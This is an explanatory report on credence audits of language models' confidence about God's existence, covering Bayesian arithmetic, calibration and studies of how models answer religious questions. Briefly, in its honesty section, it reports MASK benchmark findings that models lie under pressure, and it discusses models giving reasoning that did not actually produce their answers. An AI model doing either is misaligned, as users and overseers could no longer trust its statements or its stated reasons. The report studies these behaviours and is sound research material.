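# Credence audits and the honesty of language models on metaphysical questions

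## What a credence audit asks of a language model

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, written as a probability from 0 to 1. In a credence audit, people ask a language model to state its starting credence, how much weight it gives each piece of evidence, and its final credence, so that others can check the steps. The format comes from Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that represents rational belief by probabilities and studies the rules for revising them. Supporters hope audits will make a model's reasoning more honest on questions where nobody can look up the answer, such as whether God exists.

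The AI vendor Opper put the question to four models for its web page *What is the probability of gods*, and one of the replies is a fairly typical unaudited answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (since superseded) replied that "gods" could mean several different things, that no agreed dataset or repeatable test exists, and that considerations such as fine-tuning, suffering and religious experience bear on the question without yielding a number everyone accepts. It concluded with "not a precise percentage, but a range of rational disagreement". Most of this is true, but it doesn't show which considerations counted for much in the model's answer, or whether the model leans either way.

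Suppose the user then narrows the question to two hypotheses: theism, the view that a perfect or near-perfect personal creator exists, and naturalism, the view that the natural world is all there is. The user asks for a starting probability for theism, a weight for each piece of evidence and a final probability. A model might reply (the numbers are invented) with a starting probability of 0.2, a factor of 5 in favour of theism because the physical constants permit life, a factor of 10 against it because of the suffering in the world, and a final probability of 0.3. The user can check the arithmetic and find a mistake, because the starting probability and the two factors give a final probability of about 0.11.

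### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior is the credence someone holds before taking a given body of evidence into account, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. The Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence: how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the ratio of one hypothesis's probability to the other's. For hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E,

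$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

Suppose a driver hears the brakes squeal, and one car in ten of that age has worn brake pads, so the prior odds of worn pads are 1 to 9. If 80% of cars with worn pads squeal and 20% of cars with good pads do too, the Bayes factor is 4. The posterior odds are then 4 to 9, and the probability of worn pads is 4/13, or about 0.31. The squeal roughly triples the driver's credence that the pads are worn, but they are still more likely to be good.

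The same calculation shows the mistake in the invented reply about God. A prior of 0.2 means odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 5 and dividing by 10 gives odds of 0.125, or a probability of about 0.11, but the model wrote 0.3. Either it miscalculated or the 0.3 came from somewhere other than the stated steps. The user can also dispute the inputs and ask why fine-tuning deserves a factor of 5 and not 50. Multiplying the two factors is legitimate only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that under each hypothesis, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other.

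The numbers in a reply may multiply correctly only because the model fitted them to one another. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues avoided this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* by obtaining priors, likelihoods (the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis) and posteriors in separate conversations. An audit inside a single chat lacks this safeguard.

### Sincerity, faithfulness and calibration

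Whether an audit makes a model more honest depends on what "honesty" means, and writers on language models use the word for at least three things. A model is sincere if its internal state supports its statements. It is faithful if the reasons and numbers it gives are the ones that produced its answer. It is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence are true, and likewise at other confidence levels.

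Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, says Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes, hold calibrated uncertainty, and show reasoning that reflects what really drives its behaviour. Its entry on calibration also tells Claude not to convey more or less confidence than it has, which this report treats as a matter of sincerity rather than calibration. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) similarly uses "faithful calibration" for agreement between a model's wording and its internal confidence, but separates that from agreement between confidence and fact.

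A model can easily have one of the three without the others. If its internal state strongly supports a set of wrong dates and it reports 95% confidence in each, it is sincere but badly calibrated. A model can also be well calibrated without being sincere. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) quotes an earlier warning by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could achieve calibration merely by imitating a calibrated person. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a related case, in which the probabilities inside a model match its accuracy but its prose always sounds certain, so the user never sees the uncertainty.

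The difficult case for a credence audit is a model that fails only on faithfulness, meaning that its stated reasoning did not produce its answer. Suppose a model arrives at 0.11 for theism by absorbing the general drift of its training text, and then composes a prior and two Bayes factors that multiply to 0.11. The number may be exactly what the model's state supports, but a user who disputes one of the Bayes factors is disputing something that had no part in the answer.

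*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure honesty separately from correctness. Using 1,500 examples, Ren and colleagues asked each model about a fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent reply as its belief. They also pressured the model to assert something false, for instance by having it draft a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. They counted a statement that contradicted the belief as a lie, whether or not the belief was true. Among ten prominent models of the time, lying rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The models are old now, but the results show that a model can have more accurate beliefs without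 being more honest. The test bears only indirectly on questions about God, because Ren and colleagues deliberately left out subjective and widely debated questions.

A vague answer about God isn't necessarily insincere. A language model might give the same answer because it is uncertain, because it is withholding its opinion, or to avoid controversy. Anthropic lets Claude keep its opinions to itself, but condemns deliberately non-committal answers given to avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice".

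### Three ways to get a credence out of a model

The simplest way to find out a model's credence is to ask for it. A credence audit does this by collecting verbalised probabilities, which are the probabilities a model writes in its answers. This takes little effort and works with any model. But because a model picks each word at random, with likelier words picked more often, the same question can produce 0.1 one time and 0.2 the next. Some researchers therefore ask many times and look at the spread of answers.

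A second route goes through the lottery's weights. At each step a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose reading a credence from these. Put the question "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, add up those of all the ways of dissenting, and compute

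$$cr(p) = \frac{\text{assent}}{\text{assent} + \text{dissent}}$$

If a model assigns a probability of 0.45 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.15 to "no" and its equivalents, and the remaining 0.40 to evasions, its credence is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. This calculation leaves out the evasions, which could take up most of the probability on a question about God. The credence would then be based on only the small share that remained. Hofweber and colleagues also restrict the method to models that have not developed the ability to lie, so it assumes the sincerity that an audit is meant to ensure.

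The last method uses a model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text, instead of its output. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations without altering the model. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's forecasts were correct, and the probes' confidence was much better calibrated than the confidence the model stated. Such training needs thousands of questions with known answers, which theology lacks. But probes can also be trained to predict a model's confidence, as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) did with Google's Gemma 3 27B. Activations just before the answer accounted for at most 39% of the variation in the model's verbal confidence and 58% of the variation in a separate, calibrated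 measure. The paper treats both measures as "lossy readouts of a richer internal representation".

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while the probabilities it states in words are poorly calibrated, or the reverse, and that users see only the text.

### Whether there is a credence to report

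All this assumes that a model has credences. Keeling and Street make three claims about this assumption. Their semantic claim is that scientists who attribute confidence to a model generally mean it literally, as a description of a state like human confidence rather than shorthand for statistics about words. Their metaphysical claim is that such states plausibly exist in language models, though the evidence is inconclusive. Their epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may not track them, and the attributions may be generally false.

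Keeling and Street argue for the sceptical claim method by method. A single verbal report is sampled at random, so chance decides whether it matches any underlying credence. Repeating the question helps only partly, because the spread of answers depends on settings the user chooses, such as temperature, which makes the odds of different answers more or less even. A low enough temperature makes any model look consistent. They allow that the settings used in training might be a fair default, but they find no account of why the spread of answers should then reveal a credence. Using token probabilities raises another problem, because these attach to words and not to the propositions that credences are about. Keeling and Street reject the assent-over-dissent formula because it ignores replies such as "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious way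 to combine a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". Rewording the question also changes the result.

On this view, probes do not establish that a language model has credences. Researchers can predict from a model's activations, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. This shows that the model carries information about truth, but not that the information takes the form of beliefs, let alone beliefs held to some degree.

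Hofweber and colleagues argue that a reply such as "I am quite sure that p" combines an assent with a comment on the speaker's own state, and that credence measurements should exclude the comment. They also argue that whether a state is a belief depends on its purpose. On their view, a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, because its internal states succeed when they fit the text, whether or not the text is true. Training that rewards truthfulness can make truth the standard for these states, which makes beliefs possible.

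Newer evidence makes the sceptic's position harder to defend. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they made 16 requests, some for a probability and most for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They inferred a single hidden number from some of the replies and used it to predict the others. With the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, and one stated probability did over 90% as well as all the other replies combined. Weaker models did much worse.

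This weakens the charge that a stated number is unrelated to anything else a capable model does. It leaves the metaphysical question open, because Keeling and Street use "credence" to mean a mental state that causes behaviour, and Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Smolin and Wilder's study also supports the worry about single reports. In the two models they checked, about half the variation in stated probabilities for a given case came from differences in the reasoning the model generated before answering, so the credence, if there is one, depends partly on the conversation.

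Stricter tests exist. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) draws on a proposal by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein that belief requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, not just a verbal report. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives a way to check whether a nearly rational agent with the model's stated probabilities could have made the model's choices. That check requires sample cases whose true state the experimenter knows, so it can't be applied to the question of whether God exists.

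### Scoring the numbers

Calibration is a property of many predictions together. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days and it rains on seventy of them, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. Developers seldom report calibration for their language models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public documentation for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results for any of them.

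The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it does not. Unlike calibration, the score also depends on how well a forecaster distinguishes events that will happen from those that won't. If it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who says 0.7 every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another who says 0.9 before every wet day and 0.1 before every dry one is underconfident but scores 0.01.

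A set of stated probabilities is coherent if it follows the rules of probability. A model that gives 0.3 to "God exists" and 0.6 to "God does not exist" is incoherent, because the two must sum to 1. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) adds two checks. The first is that a narrower claim must never be more probable than a broader one that contains it, so a personal creator cannot be more likely than a creator of any sort. The second is that two descriptions of the same event must receive the same probability.

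A Dutch book is a set of bets, priced at someone's stated probabilities, that loses that person money whatever happens. With the numbers just given, a bettor could pay the model 0.30 for a ticket that pays 1 if God exists, and 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if God does not exist. The bettor spends 0.90 and is owed 1 either way.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, report a case from forecasts of stock returns. A model put the chance of a small fall at 0.4000, of a small rise at 0.3833, and of one or the other at 0.8167, although the first two numbers add up to 0.7833. Someone who bought bets on the two separate outcomes at these prices and sold a bet on the combined outcome would make a certain profit of 0.0334. Such a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book, and Andrews and Sarkar rely on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly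 when no Dutch book can be made against it. They stress that coherence is a modest achievement. A dogmatist who assigns probability 1 to a single absurd outcome is coherent, and a model's coherent answers may not correspond to anything it believes.

### Questions that no observation will settle

For a credence audit, a question is metaphysical when no expected observation will settle it. The existence of God is one such question. Tomorrow's weather is not, and neither is an unproved theorem, since a proof would decide it. Evidence may still bear on a metaphysical question, as the fine-tuning of physical constants or the extent of suffering arguably does on God's existence, and people may reasonably change their credences in response. But those credences cannot be scored as forecasts, because no one expects the answer to become known.

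No outcome is available to settle whether theism is true, so nobody can compute a Brier score for a model's credence in it or say whether a credence of 0.11 was well calibrated. A good record on elections or stock prices is relevant only if the skill carries over. Researchers can still check coherence, which requires no outcomes, and they can test faithfulness by altering the evidence and observing what happens to the answer and its stated reasons. No published experiment appears to have compared audited with unaudited models on a metaphysical question, so most of the available evidence comes from forecasting and probability tasks. Some philosophers would add that a question like this has no determinate probability for a model to report.

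## How language models answer questions about God today

A credence audit starts from the stance the model already takes. Several research groups measured these stances in 2026 by asking models about God, spirits and religion, and some tested what makes the answers change. They mostly asked for a choice, a rating or advice rather than a probability, so their results show more about which way models lean than about how strongly.

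### Stated beliefs

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) is the broadest survey. It put 42 multiple-choice questions, based on a psychologist's scheme for classifying human worldviews, to eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered every question ten times, in separate conversations with the options reshuffled. The models agreed completely on 53 of the 119 positions offered, meaning that either every model chose the position every time or none ever did.

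The question about God is which view of a divine being or creative force is correct, and the options are deism, theism, agnosticism and atheism. A model with a credence of 0.1 in theism and another with 0.4 could both reasonably choose agnosticism, so the answer reveals little about a model's credence. This question was not among the five that divided the models most, but three of those five relate to religion: whether morality has a source beyond humans, whether tradition is a reliable source of knowledge, and whether prayer, ritual or magic can change the world.

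Two runs of the same model gave different answers 13% of the time on average, compared with 22% for runs of two different models. Claude Opus 5 was the most consistent, with different answers 5% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Flash was the least, at 21%. A single run of each model is therefore weak evidence that the two disagree.

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, asked six models, most of them since superseded, to rate their confidence in various beliefs on a scale of 1 to 7. The models' averages were between 2.10 and 3.38 for a set of religious beliefs and between 5.48 and 6.07 for scientific ones. Guan also asked how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that spirits had caused various events in a fictional village, such as a recurring fever. When nobody in the story endorsed the spiritual explanations, the models' averages were between 0 and 7. These answers are close to stated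 priors, but they concern claims such as burial-ground spirits causing fevers, not the existence of a creator of the universe, and a theist could give the same answers.

### What moves the answers

The same models gave very different numbers when told to answer as someone else. When Guan described a human participant and told the model to answer as that person, average confidence in religious beliefs rose to between 5.08 and 5.49, close to the 5.39 that the participants reported. When the models answered as lifelong residents of a village where people believe that spirits exist, their probabilities for the spiritual explanations started between 26 and 63. In both cases the models were following the prompt, so neither result means that they changed their minds. But an auditor has to know whether a model gave a number as its own answer or as a character's.

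Much lighter prompts also change models' answers. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that the single sentence "You are a philosopher" moved models towards the view that reality has a spiritual dimension. A 171-word prompt built on contemplative ideas shifted more than half of the 119 positions. The researchers also let two copies of a model talk freely for 60 messages, then gave the survey with that conversation still in context. The models became more likely to call nature conscious and less likely to favour mechanistic explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions in a fresh conversation but declined all 42 after one of these dialogues, objecting to "performing certainty about things I'm uncertain about".

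Simply rewording the questions seems to matter less. In a companion survey on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, Lopez-Sola and colleagues paraphrased all 18 items, and the average scores moved by only 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 5.

Training also affects the answers. The "alive" part of that survey includes statements such as "Everything happens for a reason and on purpose". Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range on those statements before post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and below that range afterwards. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so it can't show which part of post-training caused the drop.

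*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect in three small open models from 2024. The researchers altered the models' internal activations in two ways, one to counteract safety training and the other to make the models more inclined to call themselves conscious. On a scale of 1 to 6, average belief in God rose from 4.58 to 4.81 with the first change and to 5.01 with the second. Belief in the supernatural, on a scale of 0 to 3, rose from 1.20 to 1.63 and 2.11 respectively. Accuracy on reasoning tests stayed about the same, so the models had not simply become confused.

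The direction of these changes is more informative than the levels, which look different on the two measures. A score of 4.58 out of 6 looks like fairly firm belief, while on Kim and colleagues' scale from −1 to 1 for survey answers, the unaltered models scored +0.03 on belief in God, which is almost exactly neutral. Both measures rose under both interventions, although the evidence for and against God, such as cosmic fine-tuning and suffering, was the same in every run. An audit that listed only such evidence would leave out something that changed the models' answers.

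### How models weigh testimony about the unseen

An audit also measures how much weight a model gives each piece of evidence, and Guan's main experiment comes close to doing this for testimony. Two villagers, Oren and Teo, forecast the level of a river every week for twenty weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10. Each then endorsed explanations of village events, some natural and some spiritual, and the models rated how likely each explanation was.

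In five of the six models, a natural explanation gained between 18.2 and 30.3 points when the better forecaster, rather than the worse one, endorsed it. For spiritual explanations, the difference ranged from −0.1 to 5.8 points. The sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, made little use of the forecasters' records for either kind of explanation.

Comparing percentage points exaggerates the contrast, because the same evidence moves a very low probability less. A Bayes factor of 3 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.75, but raises 0.05 only to about 0.14. Models that start near zero on spirits could give the record equal weight in both cases and still shift less on spirits. The village-resident role reduces this problem by raising the starting probabilities well above zero. With that role, the gap remained in four of the five models and closed in the fifth.

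Most of these models treat a good record of forecasting rivers as weak support for claims about spirits. This isn't obviously wrong, since skill at forecasting rivers may not extend to spirits. But that skill doesn't qualify someone to diagnose fevers either, and the models readily treated it as support there. Guan does not count the difference as an error, because the story never reveals the true causes.

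The forecaster's account of the method also mattered. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit rather than a marked post in the water, the forecaster's record counted for about 5 to 18 points less on natural explanations in all six models. It counted for almost no more on spiritual ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, an appeal to intuition reduced the record's weight by about as much, so those two models may have been reacting to the lack of a checkable method rather than to the spirit.

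Two further tests compared models with people. In the first, Guan used obscure New Age statements from an earlier study, in which people had found them more credible when attributed to a scientist (4.34 out of 7) than to a spiritual guru (3.69). The models leaned towards the spiritual leader in ten of twelve comparisons. When Guan rewrote the statements as equally meaningless physics jargon, the models favoured the scientist in ten of twelve.

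The second test concerned experts who admit ignorance. When people were told that a trusted expert considers the mechanism behind their religious belief "a mystery", they expected their confidence to fall by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. When models answered as those people, the changes were between −0.25 and +0.09. For scientific beliefs, the same words lowered expected confidence by 1.13 points among people and by 1.01 to 1.58 among the models. The models thus applied a looser standard of explanation to religion than believers did. If the weights were written down, a user could see this difference and ask about it.

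### Advice about religion, and silence about it

Many users who never ask a model whether God exists will ask it what to do about their faith. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) posed as a user who had belonged to one religion for life, felt drawn to another and wanted the model's thoughts. They wrote one question for each ordered pair of 14 affiliations, including atheism and agnosticism, and sent all 182 questions to 20 models. GPT-5.4 scored the replies from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its scores agreed closely with those of six human raters on a sample of 28.

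Compared with the baseline, Catholicism, the odds that a model would encourage leaving were 103% higher for atheism and 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses. The odds that it would encourage joining were 17% lower for atheism and 67% lower for Jehovah's Witnesses. These figures describe odds, so a 103% increase does not make encouragement twice as likely. Doubling even odds, for example, raises a probability from 50% to 67%.

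All 20 models were more supportive of joining Catholicism than of leaving it, and all 20 did the reverse for Jehovah's Witnesses. The models did not broadly agree on nine of the 14 affiliations. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured it. Israelsen and colleagues also varied the wording for three models and four affiliations, such as by replacing "feeling drawn" with "I have decided". The scores shifted, but the affiliations kept roughly the same relative positions.

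None of these results measures a model's credence. GPT-5.4 urged a Protestant to be cautious about joining the Jehovah's Witnesses partly because of shunning and pressure to conform, which are reasons for caution whether or not the doctrine is true. Models also supported leaving atheism more than leaving Catholicism, though the somewhat older models in Guan's study put low confidence in religious beliefs. Someone who inferred a model's credence in God from its advice could easily be wrong about whether it leans toward or against God's existence.

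The same consortium of religiously affiliated universities also studied how often models bring religion up unprompted. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked models 150 questions that don't mention religion, on topics such as grief, forgiveness, marriage and the meaning of life. A reply earned full credit for any reference to a religious idea, practice or leader. On average, 8.4% of replies contained one.

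Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reports that the researchers evaluated 27 models and included 14 in the results they announced. This explains why Wingate and colleagues list 27 models by name, while Baylor University's press release, *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), gives the number as 14. In the announced results, models mentioned religion in 5% to 16% of replies, depending on the topic, whereas Americans expected them to do so 45% to 59% of the time.

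Part of that gap comes from how Wingate and colleagues selected their questions. They began with 343 and kept the 150 on which models and people differed most. They also asked people what they would expect in a conversation "between two ordinary people", which may not be what those people want from a machine. The paper is also inconsistent about which topics prompt mentions of religion. Its results section reports relatively many mentions in answers about grief and few in answers about meaning and purpose, but its discussion puts grief among the categories with the fewest mentions.

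A model's failure to mention God is even weaker evidence of its credence in God's existence than its advice is. One of the questions was "How old is the universe?" GPT-5.4 answered 13.8 billion years without mentioning creation, but many people who believe in God would answer the same way.

### One website, several answers

Three of Opper's pages show how much the form of a question can affect a model's answer. Each page records a single undated run, so they illustrate the problem but cannot measure it.

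Opper's *How would you conclude the possibility of the existance of the supernatural* offered models a choice of 99%, 70%, 30% or 1%. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 chose 30%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose 1%. When Opper asked for the probability of gods without supplying options, Claude Opus 4.7 gave 10–20% for some kind of god-like entity and 5–10% for a personal god who intervenes. The other three models declined to give a number. In Opper's *does God exist?* the options included "yes", "no", "I don't know" and a request to define "god" first. After reading one another's arguments, all six models asked for a definition, including Grok 4.1 Fast, which had first answered "I don't know". GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also asked for one, although they had chosen percentages in the question about the supernatural.

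One of the three questions concerns the supernatural in general, one concerns gods and one concerns God. The answer options also distort the comparison. Suppose a model's credence is 10% and it must choose between 1% and 30%. In percentage points, 1% is closer, because it is 9 points away and 30% is 20 points away. In odds, 30% is closer, because its odds are about 4 times those of 10%, while the odds of 10% are 11 times those of 1%. Two models with the same credence could therefore choose different options, depending on which measure they use.

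The reasons the models gave don't settle which probability is right. Grok 4.20 wrote that 30% "captures this epistemic humility", and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that its 1% "accounts for our epistemic humility". Moving from 1% to 30% requires a Bayes factor of about 42, and an appeal to humility that fits both numbers can't justify that change. No model on that page stated a prior or said how much weight it gave any argument.

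### What developers tell their models

Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the published rules of either OpenAI or Anthropic, and suggest that models' silence on the subject is a by-product of training rather than a policy. Questions about God therefore fall under more general rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the headings of an earlier version, in which "Assume an objective point of view" is a user-level default and "No topic is off limits" is a guideline. Under that scheme, a user may ask the model to drop its neutral stance and state a credence. OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026. The changes summarised in its *Model Release Notes* include clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises, but nothing specific to religion.

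Anthropic says its constitution plays "a crucial role" in training. The constitution's rule against "epistemic cowardice" would cover questions about God, but if a model refuses to give a probability that God exists, the user can't tell whether it has broken the rule.

Anthropic is cautious about a second metaphysical question, whether Claude is conscious. In a passage of its constitution quoted in ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, the company says that some questions about AI sentience "may never be fully resolved" and that it wants neither to overstate nor to dismiss the likelihood that Claude has moral status. Models' answers about their own consciousness seem even less stable than their answers about God. The three small models that Kim and colleagues studied rated their own consciousness at 2.31 out of 10 on average. Counteracting their safety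 training raised that average to 4.61, while their belief in God rose by less than a quarter of a point on a six-point scale.

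## The case for making a model state its priors

Supporters of credence audits can admit that nobody knows the right probability for God's existence. They argue that a reasoner should still write down its numbers so that other people can examine the reasoning. Two people who reach different answers can then find the step where they disagree. A reader can check whether the numbers are consistent, notice when someone judges one argument by a stricter standard than the next, and see from a missing number that someone has avoided the question.

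Most of the examples come from philosophers. Manley notes in *God and the Bayesian Conception of Evidence* that writers on both sides of the debate about God often put their arguments in Bayesian form.

### Unwin's calculation

Stephen Unwin, a risk analyst who used to work in theoretical physics, published a complete calculation in his 2003 book *The Probability of God*. He starts from a neutral 50% probability that God exists and considers six pieces of evidence. He gives each a Bayes factor from a five-step scale: 10 or 2 for evidence that is more likely if God exists than if not, 1 for evidence that is equally likely either way, and 0.5 or 0.1 for evidence that is less likely if God exists.

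The first piece of evidence is that people recognise goodness. According to Thomas's *Book Review*, on a Harvard statistics blog, Unwin reasons that God would build good and evil into the world, whereas without God "goodness" is only a practical measure. Unwin assigns this evidence a factor of 10, which raises the odds that God exists from 1 to 10 and the probability from 50% to 91%. Moral evil, the harm that people do, gets a factor of 0.5 because Unwin considers it inevitable without God and doubts that God would tolerate so much of it. That lowers the odds to 5 and the probability to 83%. Natural evil, such as a deadly hurricane, gets a factor of 0.1 because it makes little sense to Unwin if God exists. That lowers the odds to 0.5 and the probability to 33%.

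Ordinary miracles come next, such as a friend's recovery after prayer. Unwin finds the studies of prayer inconclusive and relies on a personal judgement that answered prayers fit better in a world with God. A factor of 2 brings the probability back to 50%. Extraordinary miracles, such as a dead person returning to life, get a factor of 1, because Unwin thinks other accounts explain the reports equally well. Religious experience gets 2, since people are more likely to feel the presence of a higher power if one exists. The whole calculation is

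$$1 \times 10 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 2 \times 1 \times 2 = 2$$

and odds of 2 are a probability of 2/3, or 67%.

The answer depends a good deal on the prior, as Unwin concedes, and multiplying the factors assumes that the six pieces of evidence don't overlap. But anyone who rejects the 67% can now say whether they object to the prior, one of the factors, the multiplication or the choice of evidence.

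Two critics did this. A Christian writer in First Things, in an article named after the book, *The Probability of God*, kept Unwin's prior and changed three of the factors. The historian Richard Carrier, in *Crank Bayesians*, changed three others and also rejected the prior. The bottom row shows the probability each set of factors would give, starting from Unwin's prior of 50%.

| Evidence | Unwin | First Things | Carrier |
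|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of goodness | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Moral evil | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Natural evil | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary miracles | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Extraordinary miracles | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Religious experience | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Product of the factors | 2 | 80 | 1/800 |
| Probability from a 50% prior | 67% | 99% | 0.1% |

The Christian writer's product is 40 times Unwin's, and natural evil alone accounts for a factor of 10. The writer relies on the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who argues that God could not guarantee a world in which free creatures never do wrong. To explain natural evil, the writer supposes that free beings other than humans may cause it. A reader who wants to know why Unwin reached 67% and the writer 99% should therefore start by asking whether such beings could cause hurricanes.

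Of the six, Carrier changes goodness the most. He argues that people worked out their moral ideas slowly and by themselves, and that scripture accepted slavery for centuries. He would expect the opposite if a good God had given people their moral sense.

Most of Carrier's disagreement with Unwin, however, concerns evidence that Unwin left out. Carrier applies a factor of one in a million because, he says, investigators have explained a vast number of things and have never found a supernatural cause. He includes less extreme factors for other omissions, such as the fact that most of the cosmos is lethal to life, and ends with odds of 25.6 billion to one against God. In his written steps, he mistakenly multiplies 6.4 billion by 4 to get 12.8 billion. With the right product, his factors give odds of 51.2 billion to one. The mistake hardly matters to his conclusion, but readers could not have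 found it if he had only called God's existence extremely improbable.

### Where Adelstein and Carrier part

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argues for theism with the same method that Carrier uses against it. Both set a prior and then ask how likely each fact would be if God exists and if God does not. Readers can therefore compare the two arguments step by step.

Adelstein and Carrier disagree about the prior, before either has looked at any evidence. In *The Comprehensive Case For God Summarized Extremely Quickly*, Adelstein argues that God is "simply a mind without limits", and that limitless things are simpler than limited ones, just as an infinite space is simpler than one exactly 10 quintillion metres across. For doubters, he gives a more cautious estimate: if there is a 10% chance that God is simple, and a simple God has a prior of 1%, the prior is at least 1 in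 1,000. Carrier argues that the same perfection requires a great deal of specific detail. A mind can have partial or mistaken knowledge in countless ways but can know everything in only one, so he considers a perfect mind about the least probable kind. The two disagree about what makes a hypothesis simple, and no fact about the physical world would settle that.

Adelstein's fine-tuning argument is that the physical constants fall in the narrow range that complex structure requires, and that this would be surprising without God. Carrier denies Adelstein's claim, which the columnist Ross Douthat quoted in the *New York Times*, that without God the constants "could be anything". His first example is the gravitational constant, which equals 1 in natural units, so he thinks there is nothing to tune. The example is weak because setting the constant to 1 is a choice of units, and the weakness of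 gravity then reappears as the smallness of particles' masses. He argues more broadly that physicists have explained many apparent constants by deeper facts and may explain the rest.

Carrier also describes the evidence differently from Adelstein, who asks how likely a universe is to permit life at all. Carrier argues that if chance produced the universe, people should expect it to be old, enormous and almost entirely lethal to life, as it is, so he is asking how likely a universe is to permit so little life. Their factors can't be compared until they agree on a description of the evidence, and a written list makes that obvious.

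Stating one missing number, the probability of any added hypothesis, would help most with the evidence from evil. In *Theism Isn't So Crazy*, Adelstein proposes that God wants a world that looks indifferent to its inhabitants, perhaps because living in one brings benefits that last forever. If so, he argues, theism explains suffering as well as atheism does. Carrier's general rule is that any such proposal, without evidence, is at best 50% likely, and that its probability must be multiplied into the prior. Three such proposals, each at 50%, would cut a prior of 50% to 6.25%.

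Suppose both men accept that suffering is as likely under Adelstein's version of theism as under atheism, and very unlikely under any other version. The Bayes factor for suffering is then roughly the probability that God, if real, would want an indifferent-looking world. Suffering halves the odds of theism if that probability is 0.5, and divides them by a thousand if it is 0.001. Adelstein says only that it is "not terribly unlikely" that God would have some unknown reason for making such a world, so an auditor would ask him for a number.

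Written numbers also let readers notice when an author seems to use two standards. Carrier leaves Unwin's factors for evil unchanged, and together they count 20 to 1 against God. Later in the same essay, criticising another author, he gives odds of billions to one against the idea that a kind being would fail to prevent the world's horrors if it could. Carrier says he was being generous to Unwin, which accounts for the difference, but readers would not have seen a difference if he had written "strong evidence" both times.

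Adelstein puts the probability that he would exist at 50% or more if God exists, because he thinks God would create every possible person, and at "roughly zero" if God doesn't. He also suggests a prior for theism of "maybe 1%". Taken at face value, those figures make God's existence almost certain, yet in the same post he says he is about 50/50. Some factor other than these figures must be lowering his credence, possibly doubt about the argument itself.

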